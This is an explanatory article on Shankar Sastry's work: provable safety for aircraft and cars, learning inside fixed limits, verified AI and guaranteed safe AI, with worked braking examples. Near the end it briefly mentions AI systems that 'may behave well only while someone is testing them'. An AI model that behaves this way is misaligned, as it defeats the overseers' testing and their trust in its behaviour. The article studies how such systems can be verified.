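# Shankar Sastry on verified AI, safe autonomy and value alignment

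## Sastry's career and his stated views on trustworthy machines

S. Shankar Sastry is an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on control theory, the mathematics of making machines behave as intended. Since the 1990s, he and his co-authors have studied when an engineer can prove that an aircraft, a car or a robot will operate safely, and what assumptions such a proof requires. Some of the earliest work concerned air traffic, and later work included machines that learn. He co-authored a research agenda for verifying AI systems and a formal model of how a robot might work out what a person wants.

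Sastry earned his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, in 1977 and his doctorate at Berkeley in 1981, under the circuit theorist Charles Desoer. His thesis, *Jump Behavior of Circuits and Systems*, was about abrupt changes in systems that otherwise move smoothly. Control theorists now use the term hybrid system for a machine that combines continuous motion with discrete switches between modes, and much of Sastry's later work involved such systems. He taught briefly at MIT and joined Berkeley's faculty in 1983. From 1999 to early 2001 he took leave to direct the Information Technology Office at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, in Arlington, Virginia.

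He returned to chair Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences until June 2004, then ran CITRIS, a technology research centre shared by four University of California campuses, and then became dean of engineering. Sources differ on when he became dean. CITRIS's *S. Shankar Sastry* gives 2008, while the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Sosale Shankara Sastry* and the biography attached to his undated talk *Human Automation Teams in Cyber Physical Systems Transformation* give 2007. All three give 2018 as the year he stepped down. The textbooks he wrote with colleagues cover adaptive control (1989), robotic manipulation (1994) and 3-D vision (2003).

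Sastry holds the Thomas M. Siebel chair in computer science at Berkeley and still supervises doctoral students there. Berkeley's AI research laboratory, BAIR (2026), included two of them in its announcement of the 2026 graduating class. He is also founding chancellor of Plaksha University in Mohali, India. Ranganath (2022) reported the appointment in *University of California, Berkeley's dean appointed Plaksha University's founding chancellor*, and Plaksha University (2025) gave him the same title in April 2025.

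The C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute is a research partnership of universities and companies, named after the software firm C3.ai. Grainger College of Engineering's *$367 million C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Launches* (2020) described its purpose as advancing the use of AI and data science in business, government and society. Business Wire quoted Sastry as its co-director in March 2021, when Shell joined. The biography attached to his talk, which dates from 2022 or later, also lists him as co-director and as a member of C3.ai's corporate board, but whether he holds either position today is unconfirmed.

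### States, controllers and proofs

Most of this research rests on a handful of ideas, and a car closing on a stopped lorry is enough to show them.

The car's *state* is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, here the gap to the lorry, g, and the speed, v. The *controller* is the rule or program that chooses the next action from the state, for instance "brake fully once the gap falls below 30 metres". A *disturbance* is anything that affects the car and that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind, another driver, or an error in the engineer's model of the car. In this example the disturbance is the road surface, and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 4 on a wet one. The *specification* is the precise statement of what the car must or must not do, here that the gap must never reach zero.

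A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b travels v²/2b before it stops. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the distance is 25 metres on the dry road and 50 on the wet one.

Suppose engineers test the 30-metre rule by driving at the lorry 10,000 times, at that speed and always in dry weather, and the car stops every time. If those runs were a random sample of all future driving, a standard rule of thumb would put the true failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But they weren't, and on the first wet day the car hits the lorry. More dry runs would not have helped. Testing can find failures and help estimate how rare they are under the conditions tested, but it can't rule them out in untested conditions.

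A proof starts from the range of conditions instead. Take the worst braking the engineer is willing to allow for, 4, and define the margin

m = g − v²/8,

which is the gap that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on with the worst grip. While the car brakes at its actual rate b, the gap shrinks at rate v and the term v²/8 shrinks at rate vb/4. So the margin changes at the rate

−v + vb/4 = v(b/4 − 1),

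and this is never negative as long as b is at least 4. A car that begins full braking with some margin in hand therefore still has it when it stops. That holds for every starting speed and for every patchwork of wet and dry road, which is an infinite number of journeys, and nobody had to drive any of them. The states with margin to spare belong to the car's *safe set*: the states from which some controller can avoid failure whatever the allowed disturbances do.

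The proof covers only the conditions it counts as "allowed". On ice, where b might be 1, the same car needs 200 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry even though the algebra is correct. The proof also assumes that the brakes work instantly and that the sensors measure the gap correctly. Its advantage is that it lists its assumptions, so someone can check them one by one. The 10,000 dry runs also depended on assumptions, but those were unstated.

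A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes and stands for what a person or machine is trying to achieve. Suppose the car earns one point for each minute it saves and loses 1,000 points for a crash. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. A program that succeeded perfectly with this formula would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash whenever doing so saved more than six seconds, because the expected loss is a tenth of a point and six seconds is a tenth of a minute. The people who wrote the formula may not have wanted that trade. A specification, by contrast, is something the car either meets or breaks, however much time it could save.

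### The Drachten keynote

Sastry's most direct recent statement on trustworthy machines is a keynote he gave in April 2026 at the Nationaal Congres Autonomous Systems, a Dutch conference in Drachten. A preview on the Dutch technology news site IO+, *From AI to autonomy* (2026), gave the title as "From AI to Autonomy: Building Trustworthy Systems for the Real World". The account of the talk comes from IO+'s later report, *Beyond the chatbot* (2026), which is mostly a journalist's paraphrase and so a better guide to his themes than to his exact claims.

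He began by telling the audience that "the physical world is much more unforgiving than a chatbot". A user who gets a false answer from a language model can ask again, but a robot's error can wreck expensive equipment or kill someone. He added that physical skill is also harder to produce, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning takes little computation compared with the perception and movement that people manage without thinking. Engineers can get a humanoid robot to do a backflip, but he said that opening an unfamiliar door remains among the hardest problems they have.

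Only the first of these points is about safety, since a robot that can't open a door is useless but not dangerous. The two are related because a machine that moves among people must handle situations its designers did not foresee. Learning seems to be the best way to give it that ability, but it is much harder to prove things about a learned controller than about a braking rule.

According to IO+, Sastry wants to combine provable control theory with deep reinforcement learning. Control theory would set firm safety boundaries, and a large neural network would learn to handle what the equations leave out. He calls the combination "neurosymbolic reasoning". The label is a little confusing, because other AI researchers mostly use it for neural networks combined with logic or explicit rules, while much of control theory deals with continuous quantities like speed and distance. In the car example,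 the network would control the driving, and something like the margin m would determine when the car must brake, whatever the network's output.

IO+ wrote that engineers can make machines "inherently safe" this way. The braking proof would not support a claim that strong, because the boundary is only as reliable as the model it is based on, and the learned part is there because that model is incomplete. IO+ also credited the approach with teaching humanoid robots from Sastry's team to open doors and with a table-tennis win over Google DeepMind's robots. These results demonstrate skill, which suggests that the learned part works, but they don't show how much the provable part contributed.

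The other examples in the talk involved machines that must deal with other agents. His team enters the Indy Autonomous Challenge, in which driverless 500-horsepower cars race one another at up to 150 miles an hour. The cars have identical hardware, so the teams differ only in their software. He also described drones that could find people in a wildfire and lead them out. The methods come from work on drone swarms playing hide and seek, and the models have to allow for panic, because evacuees may not act rationally. In both cases the disturbance comes from another decision-maker, whose behavior is harder to bound than the effects of a wet road.

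### Incentives, institutions and AI risk

Sastry's older talk on human-automation teams is also about how people respond to machines. In the abstract, he says that people change their behaviour when automation offers them incentives, and he promises to show how to align society's objectives with Nash equilibria, which are situations where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

A textbook traffic problem that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows how drivers who each choose their fastest route can make the average trip longer than necessary. A thousand drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one that takes 60 minutes when all of them use it and proportionally less when fewer do. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half of them took the wide road, the others would need only 30 minutes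 and the average would drop to 45, but no driver gains by switching. A toll on the narrow road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time fixes this, because when traffic splits evenly, the 30-minute drive plus the toll equals the 60 minutes on the wide road. The toll changes the drivers' incentives but leaves the choice to them. The abstract also promises proofs that decentralised decisions converge while the system is still learning what people prefer. That case is harder because a real toll-setter doesn't know in advance how much each driver values half an hour.

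His statements as a university leader express similar views, though much more loosely. On his appointment at Plaksha University, he told Ranganath that students should confront "messy societal scale grand challenge problems". When Plaksha opened a new research institute in 2025, he described the institute as a place for combining technical and societal considerations in infrastructure design.

None of this addresses the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A short search for talks, interviews, testimony and signed letters found nothing by Sastry on catastrophic risk or advanced general AI, and his research topics are not enough to infer a position. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two of Sastry's collaborators, Jaime Fernández Fisac and the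 Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan, are among the signatories displayed. Sastry is not, but the page shows only part of the list. Several Berkeley professors also signed the *Open Letter* that urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. Sastry is not among its 228 signatories, but this doesn't establish his view, since many academics sign no open letters, for various reasons.

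### Former students

Sastry has supervised about 70 doctoral students, and much of the work on safety guarantees now happens in groups they lead. Claire Tomlin, who wrote her doctorate under him and worked with him on air traffic, is a professor at Berkeley. One of her students in the 2026 class, Sampada Deglurkar, told BAIR that her research provides safety assurances for AI-enabled systems, including tools that give probabilistic guarantees. Sastry's two graduates that year list other interests, Haoru Xue in general robot learning and Toby Yegian in simulation and 3-D printing.

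Aaron Ames, now at Caltech, also did his doctorate with Sastry. He is best known for control barrier functions, which are formulas like the braking margin that a controller has to keep from turning negative. Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, was advised by Sastry and Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley specialist in formal verification (using mathematics and algorithms to check whether a system meets its specification). The three wrote the verified-AI agenda together. Sadigh has also studied how a self-driving car's moves change what the drivers around it do.

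Fisac's advisers were Sastry, Tomlin and Dragan (Nash, 2019, *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac*). His doctoral research was about what a robot should do when its model of the world may be wrong. In one method he discussed with Nash, the robot tracks how predictably a nearby person is behaving and lowers its confidence in its forecasts when the person stops fitting the model. Fisac later joined the faculty at Princeton.

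## Keeping a machine within safe limits while it learns

One line of algebra is enough to find the safe set for a car closing on a stopped lorry, because the car's state has only two numbers. The safe set is harder to find for two aircraft on converging courses, because either can turn or change speed and neither crew controls what the other does. In the 1990s the aviation community was working towards "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds instead of following fixed airways. Software on the ground or on board would then have to resolve conflicts that the airways had prevented. In 1998 Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry, in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, set out a way to prove that an avoidance manoeuvre works.

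The researchers took their exact definition of failure from aviation rules. Each aircraft flies inside an imaginary cylinder called its protected zone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) gives the zone a radius of 2.5 nautical miles and a height of 1,000 feet. The 1998 paper gives a height of 2,000 feet, or 1,000 feet for flight below 29,000 feet. A conflict occurs when two cylinders overlap, so aircraft at the same altitude must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

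### Computing a safe set for two aircraft

An avoidance manoeuvre is a hybrid system. The aircraft switch between modes such as cruising, turning left and flying straight, and within each mode their positions change smoothly. Only relative position matters for a conflict. Seen from aircraft 1, the other aircraft is x miles ahead and y miles to the side, and its heading differs by an angle φ. While both fly straight, at speeds v₁ and v₂,

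dx/dt = −v₁ + v₂ cos φ and dy/dt = v₂ sin φ.

Aircraft 1's speed is the control. Aircraft 2's speed is the disturbance. It lies in a known range, but aircraft 1 cannot control it. Tomlin and colleagues treat the disturbance as the move of an opponent who is trying to cause a conflict. Real pilots don't try to cause conflicts, but a controller that can handle the worst response from aircraft 2 can also handle the ordinary ones.

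The calculation starts with the states already in conflict and works backwards in time. At each step, it adds to the losing set any states from which aircraft 2 can force a conflict whatever aircraft 1 does. If the set eventually stops growing, everything outside it is the safe set.

A Hamilton-Jacobi equation does this in continuous time. Write s for the state and give each state a score J, which starts as x² + y² − 25 and so is negative wherever the aircraft are less than 5 miles apart. Time t counts back from zero. The 1998 version of the equation is

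−∂J/∂t = min{0, max over u of min over w of (∂J/∂s) · f(s, u, w)},

where u is the control, w is the disturbance and f is the rate at which the state changes, as in the two formulas above. The expression after "max" is the best rate at which the controller can raise the score while the disturbance does its utmost to lower it. Where even that best rate is negative, the score falls as the calculation steps back in time. The "min" with zero stops it from rising again, so a state that has become unsafe remains unsafe. Once the scores settle, the states with J of at least zero form the safe set, and J = 0 marks its edge.

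In straight flight, aircraft 1 should fly as slowly as it can if aircraft 2 is ahead, and as fast as it can if aircraft 2 is behind. It needs to do this only at the edge of the safe set. Inside the set, the controller may choose any speed, so for most of the flight it can save fuel or keep passengers comfortable. Engineers use a similar arrangement in run-time assurance, where a trusted controller takes over when a monitor detects trouble.

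The car is a simpler example. At speed v, with braking a and distance d to an obstacle, it is safe if v² ≤ 2ad. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the edge of the safe set is 40 metres from the obstacle. At 60 metres the car can still move freely, but at 40 it must brake fully. If the engineer allows for braking as weak as 4 metres per second squared, the edge moves out to 50 metres. A car at 45 metres is therefore inside the first safe set but outside the second.

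Tomlin and colleagues also worked through a case with a moving obstacle, in which one platoon of automated cars follows another on a motorway. The follower can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the platoon ahead at 6. Cars within a platoon drive a metre or two apart and may bump each other in an emergency, which can speed up the follower's first car by 3 metres per second and slow the last car ahead by the same amount. In the worst case, both bumps happen at once and the platoon ahead then brakes as hard as it can. If both platoons start at 20 metres per second, the follower needs 23²/10, or 52.9 metres, to stop, while the car ahead travels 17²/12, or 24.1 metres, so a safe gap is about 29 metres. Without the bumps it would be under 7 metres. Most of the gap is therefore needed because of the bumps, which a model with only smooth motion would have left out.

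Tomlin and colleagues guessed the worst case here and then proved it correct. They warn that intuition is unreliable even for slightly different problems. For example, if the specification allows gentle collisions between platoons, braking as hard as possible may no longer be the best response.

When a manoeuvre involves switching between modes, the algorithm alternates between the continuous calculation and a check on which switches are possible. In one example, two aircraft each turn 90 degrees right, fly a half circle and resume their course. The algorithm settled after three rounds and produced a usable rule for how close the aircraft must be before they may start turning, the last moment at which they must start, and how wide the turn has to be. It also identified starting positions from which the manoeuvre fails because the turn comes too late.

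### Limits of the calculation

All these proofs hold only within the model. The half-circle example assumes that both aircraft change heading instantly and at the same moment, and that there is no wind. Treating the other aircraft as an opponent covers a wide range of behaviour but can be very cautious. A model of what human drivers or pilots tend to do would allow smaller gaps, but only if the model were right.

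The procedure's rounds of calculation can also go on for ever, and they are guaranteed to stop only for restricted classes of hybrid system. In practice, engineers often look only a limited time ahead. The 1998 paper suggests that about 20 minutes is enough for aircraft that are already near each other.

The amount of computation is a harder problem. When no formula solves the equation, a computer has to approximate J on a grid of states. For the half-circle example, Tomlin and colleagues used about 90,000 grid points, equivalent to 300 values for each of two variables, and each round took about 75 minutes on a workstation of the time. At the same resolution, three variables would require 27 million points, and six would require about 730 trillion. A computer 300 times as fast could handle only one more variable in the same time.

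A safety calculation can be misleading when the model switches modes infinitely often in a finite time, which is known as Zeno behaviour. In an autopilot example, the algorithm classed every state in the permitted flight range as safe, including corners of that range where no real control could have kept the aircraft within its limits. Tomlin and colleagues proposed to fix this by requiring the autopilot to stay in each mode for some minimum time.

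### Learning inside fixed limits

Model predictive control plans from the machine's current state, whereas a grid stores an answer for every state. The controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, takes the first step, then plans again. This takes much less computation than a grid. Learning also fits in naturally, because better data can improve the model used for planning.

Adaptive control, the subject of Sastry's 1989 textbook, adjusts a controller as measurements come in. It is hard to guarantee anything about the controller's behaviour during this adjustment. A statistical estimate tends towards the truth as data accumulate, but a safety limit has to hold at every step, including the early ones. The estimate can also be wrong even when its calculated uncertainty is small. For example, a program that learned about its brakes only on dry roads would brake too late on a wet one.

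*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez, Sastry and Tomlin, 2011) gives the controller two models of the same machine. An engineer fixes one in advance, a simple linear model with a bound on how wrong it can be at each step. A statistical method keeps updating the other. The planner runs the same candidate actions through both. It uses the learned model to estimate performance, such as how much energy the machine will use, and the fixed model to check that the machine stays within its limits. Of the plans that pass this check, it picks the one with the best estimated performance.

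The check must leave room for the fixed model's errors. Suppose some quantity must stay at or below 10, the model can be off by up to 0.5 at each step, and a feedback correction halves any deviation from the plan by the next step.

- After one step the true value can be 0.5 above the plan, so the planned limit is 9.5.
- After two steps half the old deviation remains and a new error can add to it. That makes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and a planned limit of 9.25.
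- After three steps the deviation can be 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875, so the planned limit is 9.125.

The deviation never reaches 1, so the planned limit never drops below 9. Without the feedback, the deviation would grow by 0.5 each step, and the planned limit would be zero after 20 steps.

The main theorem is that if a plan that meets the tightened limits exists now, then after one step the machine will still be within its real limits and another such plan will exist. The same argument then applies to every later step. For example, suppose the plan put the value at 9.25 two steps ahead, and the first step came out 0.5 too high. Feedback halves the error, so the old plan now leads to 9.5. That still meets the limit, which is 9.5 for a point one step away. The plan must also end in a safe set, computed beforehand, where the feedback rule alone can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

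This argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the learned model. An inaccurate model can waste energy or make the machine sluggish, but it can't push the machine past its limits. If the data are varied enough and the learning method suits the problem, the controller's actions also converge, in probability, to those of a controller that knew the true dynamics from the start.

The theorem has other conditions. The fixed model's error must stay within the bound for every permitted state and action. The sensors must measure the whole state, either exactly or with bounded noise. The safe set at the end of the plan must not be empty, and a workable plan must exist at the start. I think the error bound matters most, because someone has to supply it.

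Engineers can estimate a bound on the model's error from how badly the model fits past data, but a bound estimated from driving on dry roads fails on wet ones. For a simulated jet engine, Aswani and colleagues used calculus to derive the bound, then added a small safety margin that they describe as "subjectively-chosen".

Their experiments mostly measured performance. In one room on the Berkeley campus, the controller used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler ones. It did so by learning, from temperature readings alone, how much heat came from people, equipment and the sun. A variant saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day in a seven-floor campus building. A quadrotor, a small helicopter with four propellers, responded more quickly and steadily with the method than with a controller without learning, and it caught ping-pong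 balls that a person threw to it.

In one quadrotor test, the team made the learning algorithm unstable so that it would learn the wrong model, and the controller still kept the aircraft from crashing into the ground. The two-model design is meant to withstand this failure. The paper doesn't report how many such flights there were.

In the jet-engine simulation, the method settled faster than linear predictive control and about as well as a controller with the full nonlinear model. Each step took 0.9 seconds to compute, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 seconds for the other two controllers. The sampling interval was 0.01, so if the unit is seconds, the code was about 90 times too slow to control an engine in real time.

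*Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) presents a much faster method that also avoids computing a full safe set. It plans a path and calculates a "tube" around it that is guaranteed to contain the machine's true path, spreading the work over a graphics processor. For a simulated drone that had to replan every 50 milliseconds, the median computing time was about 5 milliseconds, compared with 188 and 887 for two earlier methods. The method also handled a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables, far too many for any grid.

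Aswani and colleagues never relax the limits, whatever the controller learns. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate in advance how much the machine will learn along a path, even from the least helpful measurements, and narrow the tube accordingly. This shrank the tube to 18% of its former volume in one simulated car problem and to 53% in a harder one. The guarantee still depends on counting every source of error. When they left out the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics with a linear model, the car strayed outside its tube in some runs of the harder problem.

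### Falsified sensor readings

Natural sensor errors can reasonably be assumed to stay within a bound, but an attacker who can alter the readings may exceed it. If the true value is 9.8 and the limit is 10, a controller that receives a reading of 7 may steer the system past the limit. Alvaro Cárdenas, Saurabh Amin and Sastry studied such attacks on industrial control systems from about 2008. As part of their defense, they used the physical model to predict what each sensor should read. Software adds up the discrepancies over time and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. After an alarm, the controller can temporarily use the model's estimate instead of the suspect reading. Detection also helps restore the earlier guarantee, because an engineer can try to widen the safety margins enough to cover falsifications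 too small to trigger the alarm.

### A humanoid that plays table tennis

At Drachten, Sastry proposed combining control theory with learned skill. *HITTER* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, combines a model-based planner with a learned controller in a humanoid robot that plays table tennis. Nine cameras track the ball. The planner models the ball's motion as a small hybrid system, with smooth flight slowed by drag and a sudden change of velocity at each bounce, and predicts where and when the ball will cross a fixed plane at the robot's end of the table. It then calculates where the racket should be and how fast it should move. A neural network moves the robot's 29 joints to get the racket there. The team trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, with two recorded human swings as a guide.

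Half a second before the strike, the planner's error was already smaller than the racket's radius of 7.5 centimetres. The robot returned 24 of 26 balls thrown at it, and its longest rally with a person lasted 106 consecutive shots before it hit the net. The person had to avoid very short balls because the robot can't reach them. The robot also can't serve or handle heavy spin.

The paper reports play against people and against an identical humanoid. It doesn't mention the win over Google DeepMind's robots that IO+ reported, and there seems to be no other record of that win. DeepMind's robot was tested differently. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) entered it in 29 competitive matches against people it had not played before. It won 13, including all those against beginners but none against the most advanced players.

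*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has since added a learned strategy for where to aim, and its humanoid played complete 11-point games against a recreational player. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* that Sony's purpose-built robot Ace is now a tough opponent for elite players.

Su and colleagues don't prove any safety property for HITTER, or claim to. Their planner predicts the ball's path and sets targets for the racket, but it places no provable limit on what the rest of the robot does, and the paper contains no safe set or bound on disturbances. In table tennis a bad prediction loses a point, but a robot swinging its arms this fast in a crowded workshop would need a separate argument that it could not hit anyone.

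## Verified AI: stating and checking what a learning system must do

Anyone who wants to prove that a machine with a neural network won't hit people must first write down what the proof should establish and in what surroundings. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) frame this as the question of whether a system S, in an environment E, satisfies a specification Φ. A program called a verifier takes these three inputs and should answer yes, ideally with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ. Chip designers ask this question routinely, but with AI all three inputs are hard to write down.

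The three published a first version in July 2016 and kept revising it until 2022, by which time its five principles had become fifteen. The abstract's wording softened from "provably correct" systems in the early version to "strong, ideally provable, assurances" in 2020. They were probably correcting the abstract more than changing their minds, since the body of the 2017 version already used the later wording.

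Their running example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera feeds a neural network, the network reports objects ahead, and a controller applies the brakes. Let Φ be the requirement that the car, while moving, never comes within 2 metres of any object. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second and brakes fully once the network reports an object within 40 metres. (The car is theirs, and so is the idea of a minimum distance. The speeds and distances are only illustrative.)

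### The environment

Tomlin and colleagues treated the other aircraft as an opponent who might do anything within a known range. On a city street, that range is so wide that some other driver could always cause a crash, and the verifier would report countless failures that no real driver would cause. The 2022 version of the agenda therefore recommends probabilities where the data support them and worst-case ranges elsewhere. For example, a model might put the chance that a pedestrian steps off the kerb between 1% and 3%, and the verifier would use whichever value in that range is worse.

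That still leaves the things nobody knows how to model. For these, the proposal is to work backwards from Φ to an assumption about the environment that would guarantee it. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) developed this idea further. The car in the example has 38 metres in which to stop. It needs v²/2b metres at braking rate b, so it meets Φ if b is at least 400/76, or about 5.3 metres per second squared. This is the weakest assumption that guarantees Φ. Assuming that the road is dry would also guarantee Φ, but it would exclude damp roads on which the car is safe.

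The car also has to check the assumption as it drives. It can't easily measure grip without braking, so it may have to monitor something cruder, such as rain and temperature, and treat every wet road as unsafe. Seshia and colleagues accept this extra caution. They had extracted assumptions of this kind only "in simple cases", and by 2022 they still thought the method needed work before it was practical. The method also depends on which variables someone chose to include in the model. If the model leaves out objects that fall from bridges, no algorithm will produce an assumption about them.

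### The specification

Specifying the network on its own would require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian that covers people in wheelchairs, people carrying mattresses and people half hidden behind vans. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, because a requirement to keep a minimum distance from objects can be written without defining a pedestrian.

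Engineers can then work out what the network must do. On a dry road, with b at 8, the car stops in 25 metres, so the network must report any object before the gap falls to 27 metres. It can miss the object at 60 metres, or misclassify a pedestrian as a postbox, without violating Φ.

This is a good move, but Φ covers much less than safe driving. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies it, and so does one that stops on a motorway for a plastic bag, even if a lorry hits it a few seconds later. Designers need further requirements, some of which conflict. The 2022 version suggests ranking them in a "rulebook" and combining yes-or-no rules with numerical scores. It also suggests inferring some specifications from data, including human demonstrations.

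A second difficulty is checking whether the car has met Φ, and specifying the whole system shifts this difficulty without removing it. Engineers can read the true gap from a simulator, but on the road the car has only its sensors. If they all miss an object, the car can't detect that it has violated Φ.

### The learning system

Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Seshia published a study of such a braking system in 2017. Sastry was not an author. Each camera image had 1,000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which allows 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits. The group's networks for versions of this system have had up to 60 million parameters. Nobody can check such a network on every possible image, and almost all of those images are meaningless noise.

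The Verified AI agenda proposes searching a space of meaningful features, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, its position and the time of day, which is much smaller than the space of possible pixel values. Six features with ten values each give a million scenes, and software can draw an image of each one. The verification results then describe recognisable situations, such as lorries at dusk, instead of pixels. However, they hold only for scenes the software can draw, and only as far as the drawings resemble what a real camera would record.

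An engineer can also make the network easier to analyze by abstraction, replacing it with a simpler model that allows for everything the network might do and perhaps some things it wouldn't. If the network keeps learning after the car is sold, someone has to repeat the analysis or prove in advance that no permitted update can invalidate it.

### Searching for violations

Even with all three inputs written down, the verifier may never finish, as with the aircraft calculations. For hybrid systems, this can happen even when the motion follows linear equations. Researchers who can't restrict themselves to an easier class of system can give up on a guaranteed answer and search for failures instead, which is called falsification.

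A falsifier treats the search as an optimisation problem. It scores each simulated run by taking the smallest gap in metres and subtracting 2. A brown lorry at noon, which the network detects early, leaves a gap of 15 metres and scores 13. A grey lorry at dusk, first detected at 30 metres, leaves a gap of 5 metres and scores 3. The falsifier keeps changing the scene in whatever direction lowers the score. When it puts a low sun behind the grey lorry, the network detects the lorry only at 26 metres and the car stops 1 metre short of it. The score is −1, so this run is a counterexample.

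Dreossi and colleagues split this work into two parts, one that searched over the car's motion and one that looked systematically for images the network would misclassify. This saves a great deal of effort because most of the network's mistakes don't affect whether the car crashes. Images don't need testing in situations where the car would stop in time even with a network that detected nothing, or would crash even with a perfect one. The method found violations of the whole-system requirement, but because a falsifier deliberately searches for failures, the number it finds doesn't show how often they happen on the road.

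Counterexamples are also useful as training data, but a set of near-identical ones, such as a thousand pictures of grey lorries at dusk, would make a poor training set. The agenda therefore recommends a generator with some controlled randomness. Every scene it produces must be physically possible, most should resemble real traffic, and the scenes must vary widely.

### Building the car correctly, or catching it in time

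The last challenge is to design a system to meet Φ from the start, instead of checking it after it is built. In one approach, a learner proposes a network, a falsifier returns a counterexample, and the learner proposes another network. The loop ends when the falsifier finds no counterexample, which is a guarantee only if its search was exhaustive.

Seshia and colleagues believe it will be "difficult, if not impossible" to synthesise correct-by-construction AI systems in many settings, including autonomous driving. In such settings they would combine proof at design time with run-time assurance, so that a verified backup takes over when one of the proof's assumptions fails.

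For the car, the backup could be a speed limit. With 38 metres to stop in, the car is safe at up to 17.4 metres per second on a wet road (b = 4) and up to 8.7 on ice (b = 1). So the car can still meet Φ on ice by driving slowly, provided its monitor detects the ice before the car needs to brake. According to the 2022 version, existing methods handle only particular classes of system, or need engineers to design the monitors and fallbacks by hand.

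Sometimes the backup is a person, a case that Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia studied in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014). Their algorithm starts from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must "always" or "eventually" be true, and tries to build a controller that meets it without human help. If the environment can force any such controller to fail, the algorithm finds how and picks conditions to monitor that would give warning. The resulting controller must alert the driver early enough for them to react, and otherwise bother them as little as possible.

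Those two demands conflict. A driver who needs 4 seconds to take over covers 80 metres at 20 metres per second. If the car then needs 27 metres to stop with room to spare, the alert must come 107 metres before the obstacle, and at that distance many alerts will turn out to be unnecessary. The guarantee also holds only if the driver responds within the stated time and then does the right thing. The team demonstrated the algorithm on small driver-assistance problems, which falls short of showing that a bored driver on a motorway would meet those conditions.

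Sastry did not co-write *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017), by Stoica, Song and twelve colleagues, though readers sometimes credit him with it. The paper shares some ideas with the verified-AI agenda: a system should detect inputs unlike its training data and then slow down, stop or hand over to a human, and it should test actions in simulation before taking them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

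A minimum distance is an unusually easy requirement to state. The obvious objection to verified AI is that most of the world is hard to model precisely, and most kinds of harm to people are hard to define precisely. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry raise much of this objection themselves. Their answer, as in the car example, is to specify the whole system, prove what can be proved and monitor the rest. That works when a physical quantity is a good proxy for the harm. Nobody has an equivalent of the 2-metre minimum for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and specifying the whole system instead of the component doesn't provide one.

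Seshia later co-authored a more ambitious proposal that must address this problem directly, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Sastry and Sadigh are not among its seventeen authors. The paper cites the verified-AI agenda as a central example of its approach, and the parts correspond closely. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings and plays the role of E, a safety specification plays the role of Φ, and a verifier produces the guarantee. The paper's design for a self-driving car also resembles the Berkeley work, with a full specification for known scenarios, a smaller one for everything else, and monitors that trigger the backup.

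They mostly add more ambitious goals. They want guarantees for systems that may be more intelligent than people and may behave well only while someone is testing them. They also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1 and automated searches for bad inputs at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

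The guarantee can be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The true probabilities could be much higher, but the guarantee weakens quickly over longer plans even when the model is rarely wrong. Someone must also estimate ε.

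They answer the complaint that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably would itself need a good model of the world, so such models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a safety proof has to cover all the ways that things could go wrong, while a dangerous plan has to work in only one way, and its author can choose one that is easy to predict. Their more convincing argument is that a model at least makes its assumptions explicit, as the braking proof illustrated.

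### Critics and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification, and he maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that the guaranteed-safe approach moves the problem without solving it, because its advocates still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He added that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for today's verification tools.

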